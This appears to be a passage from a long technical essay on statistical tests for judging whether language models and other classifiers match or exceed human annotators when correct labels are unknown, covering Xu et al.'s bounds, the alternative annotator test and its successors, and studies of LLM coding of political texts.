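*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) also uses a square root, in a method for comparing a model with people when nobody knows the right answers. The method calculates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Unlike most claims of superhuman scores, this method doesn't treat the crowd's label as correct, but each bound needs an assumption.

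The assumption about the annotators is that their correct answers are positively correlated, meaning that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. This is normally reasonable, since some items are easier than others for everyone.

Two annotators who are both right about an item must agree on it, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Under the assumption, they are both right at least as often as they would be if their answers were unrelated, which is the product of their accuracies. Write aᵢ for the accuracy of annotator i:

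P(i and j agree) ≥ P(i and j are both right) ≥ aᵢ × aⱼ

Xu and colleagues average this over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves. On the right-hand side, the average of all the products is the square of the average accuracy. Therefore:

average accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

If people agree with one another 81% of the time, the average person can be right at most 90% of the time. A model that scores 85% is above their agreement rate, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than the average person.

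Pairing annotators with themselves inflates the bound, because annotators always agree with themselves. Xu's team therefore also uses a version that leaves these pairs out. That version can fall slightly below the true average when annotators differ in accuracy, but with many annotators the two versions are almost the same.

The team evaluates the model by its agreement with the aggregate label, usually a majority vote. This assumes that, on items the aggregate gets wrong, the model is right at least as often as it gives any one wrong label. Random guessing only just meets this condition.

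The proof compares two sums. The model agrees with the aggregate when both are right, and also when it repeats one of the aggregate's errors. The model is correct when both are right, and also when it is right and the aggregate is wrong:

agreement = P(both right) + P(model repeats the aggregate's error)

true accuracy = P(both right) + P(only the model is right)

A model's accuracy and its test score against majority-vote labels both count the items that the model and the majority label correctly, so they differ only on items the majority gets wrong. If the model corrects the majority's errors at least as often as it repeats them, its accuracy is at least as high as its test score.

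### The confidence score

Both bounds come from a limited number of test items, so either could be off by chance. Xu and colleagues account for this with Hoeffding's inequality. With N items, the chance that an observed rate is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to rates that are too low.

Call the observed bound for people U and the model's observed agreement L. The method raises U² by an allowance t₁ and lowers L by an allowance t₂, chosen so that the two bounds just meet:

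L − t₂ = √(U² + t₁)

The confidence score is then:

S = 1 − exp(−2N t₁²) − exp(−2N t₂²)

If the assumptions hold, the probability that the model is more accurate than the average annotator is at least S. One can choose the allowances by setting t₁ to half the gap between L and U, or by searching for the values that give the highest score.

In one of the paper's tests, U is 0.879, L is 0.919 and there are 10,000 items. Half the gap between U and L is 0.02. The raised bound for people is √(0.879² + 0.02) = 0.890. Subtracting this from L gives a t₂ of about 0.029. The score is 1 − exp(−8) − exp(−16.5), or 0.9997.

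The score accounts only for the chance that the selected items were unrepresentative, so it would be just as high if the model had copied thousands of errors from the crowd.

### Shapes, colours and sentences

To test the method, Xu's team needed tasks with known answers, so it generated 100 images with 20 to 40 coloured objects in each and asked ten Mechanical Turk workers which of three colours was most common. For another 100 images, the question was which of five shapes was most common. The competing models detected and counted the objects. The team trained a strong version on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128.

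| | Colours | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker's accuracy | 83.6% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy when another worker is right | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| Weak model's accuracy where the vote is wrong | 100% | 57.9% |
| Strong model's accuracy where the vote is wrong | 100% | 89.5% |

Both assumptions held. Workers were right more often when a colleague was right, and the models usually gave the correct answer when the vote failed. Both bounds held too. The strong model passed the test with more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. For the weak model on colours, the two bounds were too close to show a clear difference.

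The upper bound on people's accuracy was probably looser for shapes than for colours. In the 2023 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report average kappas of 0.60 for colours and 0.24 for shapes. If the answers were spread evenly over the options, these kappas imply upper bounds of about 0.86 and 0.63, roughly two and nine percentage points above the workers' real accuracy.

However, this test favored the model. The detectors apparently learned from the correct contents of the generated images, not from workers' answers, so they could not learn the workers' mistakes. The percentages for shapes are also consistent with the vote being wrong on only 19 images, 11 of which the weak model got right.

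The team then applied the bounds to published results on two collections of English text whose right answers are unknown. Three people rated each sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which scores sentiment on either two or five levels. SNLI has 10,000 test pairs of sentences, and five people judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The models in those results date from 2015 to 2020.

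| | SST, five levels | SST, two levels | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for people, without self-pairs | 0.660 | 0.939 | 0.879 |
| Bound for people, with self-pairs | 0.790 | 0.960 | 0.904 |
| Best earlier model | 0.510 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| First pretrained model listed (2018–2019) | 0.555 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Best model from 2020 | 0.591 | 0.971 | 0.919 |

On SNLI, the model SemBERT reached an accuracy of 0.919, above both versions of the bound for people. Its confidence score was 0.9997, or 0.9999 with the best choice of allowances. On two-level sentiment, StructBERT's lead was almost as large, but with only 1,821 test items its confidence score was between 0.47 and 0.62. BERT's smaller lead on that task gave a score below zero, which means the method provides no guarantee.

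These scores use the bound that excludes self-pairs, in which an annotator is paired with themselves. With self-pairs included, the bound is 0.904, and the same formula gives SemBERT a confidence of only about 0.6 to 0.7. That bound is probably too strict, because SNLI's annotators came from a large pool, where self-pairs would be a tiny share of all pairs.

No model passed on five-level sentiment, but this doesn't show that people were better, because a very accurate model can have a low estimated minimum accuracy when the aggregate labels are poor. Xu and colleagues also advise having more annotators than classes, and this task had three annotators for five classes.

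The comparison is also only with the average individual annotator. On two-level sentiment, a vote of five workers in GLUE scored higher than StructBERT (97.8 against 97.1), although the two figures measure different things.

### The ten comments again

In the invented example of three annotators, one model and ten comments, the right answers are known, so both bounds can be checked.

The annotator pairs agree on 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 of the comments, an average of 0.533. The square root of this average gives an upper bound of 0.730 on the annotators' average accuracy, which is slightly too low because their true average is 0.733. The bound fails because it assumes that both annotators in a pair are right at least as often as they would be if their correct answers were independent, and two of the three pairs break this assumption. Annotators A and B have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, so they should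 both be right on at least 0.56 of the comments, but they are both right on only 0.5. The same is true of B and C. If these two pairs had met the assumption, the bound would have been at least 0.757. Including each annotator's agreement with themselves raises the bound to 0.830, well above the true average.

The model agrees with the majority vote on 70% of the comments, so its minimum accuracy is 70%. Its true accuracy is 80%, above this bound, because it also correctly labels the only comment that the vote got wrong.

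The minimum of 0.7 is below 0.730, so the method doesn't certify the model, even though the model is more accurate than the average annotator. No model could have passed with only ten comments, because even one that matched the vote on all of them would have a confidence score below zero.

### Models that copy the crowd's mistakes

The method's main weakness is that a model trained on crowd labels may learn the crowd's shared errors. If the model repeats errors in the aggregated labels more often than it corrects them, its test score is no longer a lower bound on its accuracy.

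An invented case shows how badly this can go. Suppose a yes-or-no test contains some items that mislead most people, and that annotators' mistakes are otherwise unrelated:

| | Ordinary items (70%) | Misleading items (30%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 95% | 40% | 78.5% |
| Two annotators agree | 90.5% | 52% | 79.0% |
| The vote of a very large crowd is right | 100% | 0% | 70% |

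The bound for people is √0.79, or about 0.89, which is correctly above their average accuracy. A model that always gives the crowd's answer agrees with the vote on 100% of items, so it passes the test easily, and with enough items its confidence score is close to 1. But it is right only 70% of the time, less often than the average annotator.

The same reasoning shows how many label errors SemBERT would have to copy to undo the SNLI result. Its agreement with the aggregate labels was 0.04 above the bound for people. If fewer than 4% of those labels are wrong, even copying every error would not cancel that lead. If 8% are wrong, the model would have to repeat three quarters of the errors and correct the other quarter to cancel it. That seems like a lot, but nobody can rule it out from the votes alone.

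Copying happens with current models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing to look for wrong labels in benchmarks. One leading reward model, a type of model that scores chatbots' answers during training, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It was therefore right on at most 22% of these items, so the assumption fails for that model. Land and Bikel say this is consistent with the model having seen the benchmark or been tuned too closely to it. The other models may still satisfy the assumption, but a method that relies on models' answers probably finds fewer of the errors that most models share.

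They also found that errors spread from one benchmark to another. Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared in benchmarks built from it, sometimes in many variants. A model can therefore learn a wrong label from one data set and gain points for it on another. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a related finding that models trained on majority labels inherit biases against the views of minority annotators.

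A model that never saw the crowd's labels could still make the crowd's mistakes, such as taking a jaguar for a leopard, as most people do. If many workers use the same chatbot, the aggregate labels may contain errors that another language model also makes. In the 2023 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues mention collusion between annotators as a case where the assumptions may fail, but they don't discuss models that copy the crowd.

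Their remedy for doubtful assumptions is to obtain a small set of verified labels. For the bound on the model, the check is whether the model corrects the aggregate's errors more often than it repeats them. If 8% of the aggregate labels are wrong, verifying 500 random items would give about 40 errors. That is enough to detect a model that repeats far more errors than it corrects, but not to tell which is more common when the rates are close.

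The verified items need to be a random sample. Checking only the items where the model and the crowd disagree would save money, but it would miss every copied error, because the model and the crowd agree on those items.

With 500 verified labels, one could also score the model and the annotators directly, without the bounds. At an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error would be roughly 2.6 percentage points. Xu's bounds are most useful when collecting that many verified labels is too expensive, but there are still enough to make copying unlikely.

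Both approaches require each item to have exactly one correct label, so neither helps when the answer depends on who is asked, as it may for the Wikipedia comments.

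## The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure, the alt-test, for deciding when researchers may use a language model instead of a human annotator if nobody knows the right answers. The test checks whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. It gives a yes or no, whereas rater equivalence gives the number of people a classifier is equivalent to.

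### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Several people label the same items. The test then leaves one of them out and scores that person and the model against the rest. On each item, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. If three of the four remaining annotators called a comment an insult, "insult" scores 0.75 and "not an insult" scores 0.25. For ratings on a scale, the score depends on how close the rating is to the others' ratings, and for free text, it depends on how similar the text is to what the others wrote.

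For each left-out annotator, the test calculates two shares:

- M is the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the annotator.
- H is the share on which the annotator scores at least as high as the model.

A tie counts towards both, so M and H usually add up to more than 1.

Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test lets it fall slightly short. Researchers choose an allowance, ε (epsilon), and use a paired t-test to check whether H − M is below it:

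t = (H − M − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The more negative t is, the lower the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the model if it really trailed by ε. If the p-value is low enough, the model "beats" that annotator.

Calderon and his co-authors suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They let the model trail experts by a wider margin because replacing an expert saves more money.

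The word "beats" can therefore mislead. Suppose a model scores higher than an annotator on 14 of 100 items, lower on 20 and the same on 66, so M is 0.80 and H is 0.86. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is 0.25 and the model doesn't beat the annotator. With ε at 0.2, the p-value is 0.009 and the model beats the annotator, even though the annotator scored higher on more items.

The test repeats this for every annotator, which gives the model several chances to win by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for this by requiring lower p-values. With three annotators, the model beats all of them if every p-value is at most 0.027, or two of them if the two lowest are at most 0.018. The model's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, and it passes if that is at least 0.5, so it has to beat two annotators out of three.

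The paper compares models by their average advantage probability, the average of M over the annotators. It estimates how often a model's label fits the other annotators' labels at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator's label does. Unlike the winning rate, it doesn't depend on ε.

### Ten data sets and six models

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten existing data sets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and two small open-weight models. The table shows the results when the models were given no labelled examples. The open-weight models can't process images, so they weren't tested on two of the data sets.

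| Data set and task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX (how are two words related?) | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A (sentiment about a restaurant's food, service and so on) | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S (a restaurant review's star rating) | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram (describe an abstract shape) | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
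| Framing (how do articles present climate change?) | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts (quality of instructions to a chatbot) | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion (features of skin lesions in photographs) | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| LGBTeen (emotional support for queer teenagers) | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench (which chatbot conversation is better?) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
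| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

At least one model passed on eight of the ten data sets. On a ninth, SummEval, two models passed once their prompts included four labelled examples. No model passed on MT-Bench. Only 25 of the 56 combinations in the table passed, so one model's success on a task is weak evidence that another will succeed.

The result could also vary within a data set. On the skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

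Calderon and his co-authors recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. Models typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass with ε at 0.1.

### Passing with an accuracy of 0.38

GPT-4o passed on WAX, although it matched the crowd's majority label on only 38% of items. The crowd workers saw two associated words, such as "shark" and "sharp", with an explanation of the link, and chose one of 16 types of relation. Two workers chose the same type 33% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26. Since a left-out worker often disagreed with the others, GPT-4o only had to do about as well as that worker. It beat four of the eight workers, the minimum needed to pass.

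Having many labels to choose from probably helped the model pass. In the paper's simulations, adding categories made the test easier to pass when the annotators were unreliable. With more categories, the model and the left-out person more often each choose a label that none of the other annotators chose, and the test counts this as a tie.

The allowance was also lenient for annotators who agreed this little. An ε of 0.1 is standard for crowd workers, but the paper advises a lower value when agreement is weak. When Calderon's team varied ε for four of the models, none passed with a value below 0.05 on any data set except CEBaB-S. With ε above 0.3, nearly all passed on nearly every data set. GPT-4o's pass on WAX therefore probably depends on the allowance.

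The result also depends on the large sample. In 100 random draws of three workers and 100 items, GPT-4o's winning rate on WAX averaged 0.17. With three workers, a model needs a winning rate of at least 0.67 to pass, so GPT-4o can't have passed in more than about a quarter of the draws. A researcher who followed the paper's advice on sample size would probably have rejected it.

GPT-4o may still be about as useful as one more worker of this kind. That is a weak reason to use it, since one worker's label poorly predicts another's.

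### Ties and rare labels

Ties matter even more in the invented example of ten comments, three annotators and a model that marks only comment 1 as an insult. Judged by agreement with the other two annotators, the model does better than A on one comment, B on one and C on two. It ties on every other comment, so its average advantage probability is 1.0.

The program that always says no also scores 1.0, because it does better than each annotator on one comment and ties on the other nine. The majority vote and a perfect classifier would score 1.0 too, so the measure can't be used to distinguish between the four.

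When the two remaining annotators disagree, every answer scores 0.5. With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, a model can therefore lose only when it disagrees with all three. These annotators were unanimous only on comments 8, 9 and 10, which they called harmless.

Ten items are too few for the test, because the t-test needs at least 30. But with 100 comments in the same proportions, the program that labels every comment "no" would beat all three annotators, even with no allowance. Calderon and his co-authors tell researchers to report how much the annotators agree. Here that would have revealed the problem, since these three agree no better than chance.

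Something similar happened with real data from SummEval, whose experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, one of the small open-weight models, also gave the top score most of the time, and it passed the test for consistency with an advantage probability of 0.87. Most of the other models had a probability of around 0.45, because they gave the top score only about 30% of the time. But across all four aspects of quality, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's.

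For cases like this, the paper proposes weighting each item by the inverse of how common its label is, so that every class counts equally. The label is the majority vote of the remaining annotators. Suppose 10% of comments are insults, and a left-out annotator recognises two thirds of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments. Without the weights, a program that labels every comment harmless scores only 0.02 lower than this person, so it would pass with enough items. With the weights, it scores 0.31 lower and fails.

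The correction wouldn't catch the program in the ten-comment example, however. A classifier that never loses an item still scores 1.0 whatever the weights.

### When the majority is wrong

Calderon and his co-authors prove that a model which always predicts the majority vote has an average advantage probability of 1, and they call such a model optimal. For ratings on a scale, the optimal model predicts the annotators' average.

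A model that always predicts the annotators' majority label never loses to the left-out annotator. If that annotator chose the majority label, the model ties. If they chose another label, the majority label had at least as many votes as theirs. Leaving them out removes a vote from their label and none from the majority label, so more of the remaining annotators agree with the model than with them.

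"Optimal" here means closest to these annotators, which need not mean most accurate. Suppose three annotators all give the same wrong answer on a quarter of the items and the right answer on the rest. A model that copies them ties on every item and passes, but a model that is always right loses on a quarter of the items, so it trails by 0.25 and fails even with the allowance for experts.

Xu and colleagues' superhuman test has a similar weakness with models that copy the crowd but, unlike the alt-test, it is presented as a measure of truth. The alt-test paper recommends expert annotators where possible, because their shared view is more likely to be right. Using experts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the test is harder to justify with untrained annotators on a task that misleads most people.

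For questions with known answers, the paper suggests scoring both the model and the human annotators against those answers and setting ε to 0. It gives the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model scores above the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

### Disagreement, single experts and minority views

Calderon and his co-authors write in their limitations section that high disagreement usually makes the test harder to pass. When the remaining annotators are inconsistent, whether the model or the left-out person matches them is partly luck, and the results are too noisy to show a win. They see this as useful, since a failed test may alert researchers to unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. But they acknowledge that a model can pass against weak annotators, and that someone could choose weak annotators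 on purpose. To address this, they recommend publishing the human labels and agreement figures, using a smaller ε and labeling more items.

Researchers who can afford only one expert can treat that expert's labels as the reference and hire several non-experts. They then test whether the model matches the expert about as often as each non-expert does. This comparison helps them decide whether the model or non-experts should label the remaining items, but the weaker the non-experts are, the better the model looks.

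In tasks such as finding hate speech, the only annotator who flags an item may belong to the group it attacks. For such cases, the paper suggests giving more weight to items that only one person flagged, giving more weight to certain annotators, or changing the scoring so that some labels count for more. All three adjustments are easy to add, but they let the researcher decide whose opinion counts, and a different choice of weights could change the result.

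### A successor and a rival

Three of the alt-test's inventors helped write its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). *AltRA-Test* points out that the original test needs the same people to label many items, while crowd workers often label only a few. Eleven of the 20 data sets collected for the paper didn't meet this requirement.

Their test draws three human labels for each item and measures their chance-corrected agreement (alpha), then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures alpha again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the evidence shows that disagreement, 1 − alpha, rises by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.6 with only human labels, it must stay above 0.56 with the model's label included.

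Calderon advises shrinking the allowance when people agree less, whereas the new test's allowance grows. In simulations, a model that answered at random therefore began to pass the new test once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2, which would rule out the ten-comment example. WAX, with a similar measure at 0.26, would just qualify.

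In their main simulations, where the right answers are known, the new test accepted more of the models that were better than people than the alt-test did, when both wrongly accepted worse models at the same rate. In another simulation, where people tended towards a particular wrong label and the models didn't, the alt-test accepted 18% of the worse models and the new test accepted 2%. But if that simulation used the same error rates as the main ones, the correct label was still the most common answer, so none of these simulations covers tasks where most people are wrong.

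On real data, the new test and the alt-test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. Almost the same number of models passed each test, 44 for the new test and 42 for the alt-test, but they were often different models. On a data set about irony, nine models passed the new test and none passed the alt-test. Nobody knows which test was right, because these data sets have no verified answers.

One data set, made up of photographs, had verified answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the alternative annotator test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is the best evidence that such a test can pick out good annotators, although people were right on 94% of these photographs, so a majority vote would seldom have been wrong.

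Newer models still fail often. Across 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, 95 of 201 combinations of model and data set passed with the best prompt for each. Omar's team also looked at minority views in a data set on the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test drew on all the annotators, but only one also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

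In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose a rival test, which replaces one annotator at a time with a model and checks whether the group's agreement stays about the same. A model can fail by making the group agree more. Their model passed on film ratings but not on judging political statements. The test suits studies of how people's judgements vary, but a researcher who just wants good labels has no reason to reject a model for being more consistent than people.

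### How researchers have used the test

Some studies give the model more chances to pass than the test accounts for. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alt-test to grading students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But the study tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. The alt-test corrects for comparisons with multiple annotators, but not for trying dozens of combinations. Anyone who picks the best combination this way should test it again on new answers.

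Other studies have had too little data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators judged ten pairs of texts each, far too few to test anyone separately, so the paper reported only the advantage probability. In one task of *From Directions to Regions* (2026), the three annotators and the model agreed on all 29 items, and the paper calls the model "statistically indistinguishable" from people. But perfect agreement on 29 items is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about one in ten, and the alt-test checks only that a model isn't much worse than people.

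In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students served as annotators and could discard items they felt unable to judge. Allowing this was sensible for label quality, but it means the result doesn't cover the items they found too hard.

The choice of items can also favour the model. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate code and the notes programmers write about it. Across all items, the best models agreed with the raters less than a left-out person did. On items the raters disagreed about, some models seemed to do better than people. But when the researchers put a left-out person in the model's place on the disputed code summaries, that person showed the same kind of advantage. If researchers select items because certain people disagreed on them, those people will look unreliable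 next to anyone who had no part in the selection. An alt-test run only on disputed items would have the same bias.

A model can also pass the alt-test and still distort a study's findings, according to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). It compared alt-test results with the risk that a model's labels would lead to wrong statistical conclusions, and found that the relationship varied by task. For example, if researchers use a model to find out which of two forums has more insults, it could do as well as people on most comments but flag too many on one forum, perhaps because it misreads the slang there. The model might pass the alt-test, and the researchers would still report a difference between the forums that doesn't exist.

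## Coding political texts with language models, researchers and crowd workers

Political scientists often sort thousands of speeches, articles or posts into categories, which they call coding, and they have usually trained students or paid crowd workers to do it. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT matched trained research assistants' labels about 25 percentage points more often than crowd workers did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared newer models with researchers and crowd workers, without treating anyone's labels as correct.

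### ChatGPT and the research assistants

Gilardi and colleagues trained political science students to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. The labels covered relevance, topic and the writer's stance on an American internet law, among other things. Two Mechanical Turk workers labelled each text using the same written instructions, as did gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model cost about a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of what the workers cost.

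The team scored only texts on which two students agreed and counted an answer as accurate if it matched their label, so the students' shared labels were correct by definition. The students' training may also have taught them conventions that the instructions left out, which would lower everyone else's scores. But ChatGPT didn't have that training either, so the missing training doesn't explain why it did better than the workers.

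ChatGPT did better than the crowd workers, but its labels could still be poor. When asked whether tweets from January 2023 were about content moderation, a yes-or-no question, it agreed with the students only 59% of the time.

The team also measured consistency. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time, two students 79%, and two runs of ChatGPT 91%, or 97% with a setting that makes its output less random. Two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than like two people, and a model can repeat a mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least four fifths of its answers were the same, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong.

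### The same rules for everyone

Nakamura and two colleagues, all doctoral students at Harvard, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat or whether a parliamentary speech uses emotional language. They drew 100 texts at random for each question and labelled them separately, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts.

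The team also recruited 165 American crowd workers, who each judged 20 texts from one study: the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. At least ten workers did each task.

All coders followed the same written rules. Most of the original studies hadn't published their rules, so the team had GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models in the comparison, draft them from each article. The team then checked and corrected the drafts, in which the definition and each rule were at most ten words long.

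Some of the rules don't specify how to label hard cases. The climate security rules, for example, list "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction" as borderline but don't give a label for it. One of the 100 speeches warns that environmental damage threatens the survival of the people of the Maldives, and a careful reader could defend labeling it either way.

### How often students and models agreed

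Agreement among the students ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on an opponent in campaign messages to −0.02, about what chance would produce, for emotional language. The team split the 14 tasks into those above and below an alpha of 0.4.

| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, students with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha, models with students (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
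| Disagreement among models, students unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did worse than the rest. On the less reliable tasks, every other model agreed with the students at least as well as the students agreed with one another. On the more reliable tasks, some models did about as well as another student would have, but the weakest of the twelve was 0.14 below that level. Nakamura and colleagues call the two levels of agreement comparable, but they did not set a margin in advance or run a formal replacement test like the alt-test.

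The last two rows show 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is the chance that two randomly drawn models disagree, and it ranges from 0 when all 13 agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. Disagreement among models was about three times as high on texts the students disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts or the rules were ambiguous, and argue that a model's disagreement with a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error.

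Even so, a value of 0.25 corresponds to a split of about 11 models to two. Because this is an average, the models may have split evenly on some of these texts and agreed completely on others. The published figures imply that when the students split two to one, a model agreed with the majority about two thirds of the time.

### Where the crowd workers stood

The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did. On the 20-text samples, the mean alpha with the students was 0.329 for models and 0.199 for workers, and the 95% range for the difference was 0.03 to 0.23. The models had the higher alpha in 11 of the 14 studies. The largest exception was a question about whether Chinese state media portrayed the West as dysfunctional, where the workers' alpha was 0.43 and the models' was 0.22.

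Half of the texts were chosen because models disagreed on them. This probably hurt the models' scores more than the workers', so it doesn't explain the models' lead. Familiarity might explain some of the gap between workers and students. The students' team had read each article in full to write the rules, while the workers first saw the rules in a survey that took a median of 12.8 minutes.

The 0.199 is also an average over individual workers. In two of the studies, on the texts where the models agreed most, a worker gave the same label as a model 68% of the time. If the workers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of eleven workers would match the models' usual label about 90% of the time. A project that pools its crowd labels would therefore lose less by using workers than the comparison suggests.

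The texts that were hard for the models were also hard for the workers. The chance that two workers disagreed was 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most and 0.38 on those where the models agreed least.

### What equal agreement can hide

From these results, Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone". This does not follow, because equal agreement need not mean equal quality. For example, suppose a fifth of the texts are misleading, each has a correct yes-or-no label, and mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

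| | Right on clear texts (80%) | Right on misleading texts (20%) | Right overall | Agreement with a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 90% | 50% | 82% | 75.6% |
| Model X | 90% | 0% | 72% | 75.6% |
| Model Y | 90% | 100% | 92% | 75.6% |

Both models agree with a student exactly as often as two students agree with each other, although one model is ten points less accurate than the students and the other is ten points more accurate. The models also disagree with the students, and with each other, mostly on texts where the students disagree among themselves. The real data have the same patterns, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether a model is less or more accurate than the students.

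Different language models make some of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and their majority label served as the reference. All nine models disagreed with the reference on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of these pairs may have more than one defensible label, so the models did not necessarily misread all 51. When the models were unanimous, they matched the reference 90.9% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

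The human baseline was also weaker than it could have been. The students had no training, pilot round or discussion afterwards, because the team wanted people and models to have the same information. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, and that they did not compare models with trained experts. The students also wrote the paper, so they had a stake in the outcome, though they could hardly have biased their labels towards the models' labels without seeing them first.

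### Checks against outside coders

The team ran three checks on whether its own labels were unusual. For three of the 14 studies, it had the original coders' labels for the same question, and the students disagreed with those labels no more than with one another.

For two other studies, on climate security and World Bank loan conditions, five specialists with doctorates labelled the crowd's 20 texts.

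| Share of identical labels | Texts where models agreed most | Texts where models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Specialists and students | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Specialists and models | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Specialists and crowd workers | 68.3% | 65.8% |

This is the paper's best evidence that disagreement among models indicates a difficult text, since the texts they disagreed on also divided people who know the subject. The first column also makes it unlikely that students and models misread many of the easy texts in the same way. The second column is weak evidence of who was right, because the specialists themselves often disagreed. Crowd workers matched the specialists more often in that column than students or models did. With ten texts from each study, that could be luck, but it is a reason not to assume that workers are the worst choice for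 contested material.

The third check used three other collections whose detailed coding rules were available. One contains sentences from British party manifestos, coded as economic policy, social policy or neither. Alpha was 0.51 among the students and 0.45 among the six original expert coders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached about 0.44 with those experts. Results were similar for spotting nostalgia in manifestos.

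The third collection consists of reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories. Alpha with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5, 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46 for the students. The models may have followed the long rules more carefully than people using them for the first time. They may also have seen some of the original labels during training, because the data set was published in 2015.

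Together, these checks make it more plausible that good models code clear texts about as well as careful people who follow the same rules.

### Clearer rules, more agreement

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether replacing vague rules with better ones reduces disagreement. The task was to decide whether texts advising American presidents during Cold War crises focused on an opponent's politics or on military matters. After one of the researchers revised the rules, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Two of the smallest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised rules, which were longer.

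The printed definitions and rules hardly changed. The main addition was four worked examples, two political and two military, which suggests that a few examples can resolve questions that a definition leaves open.

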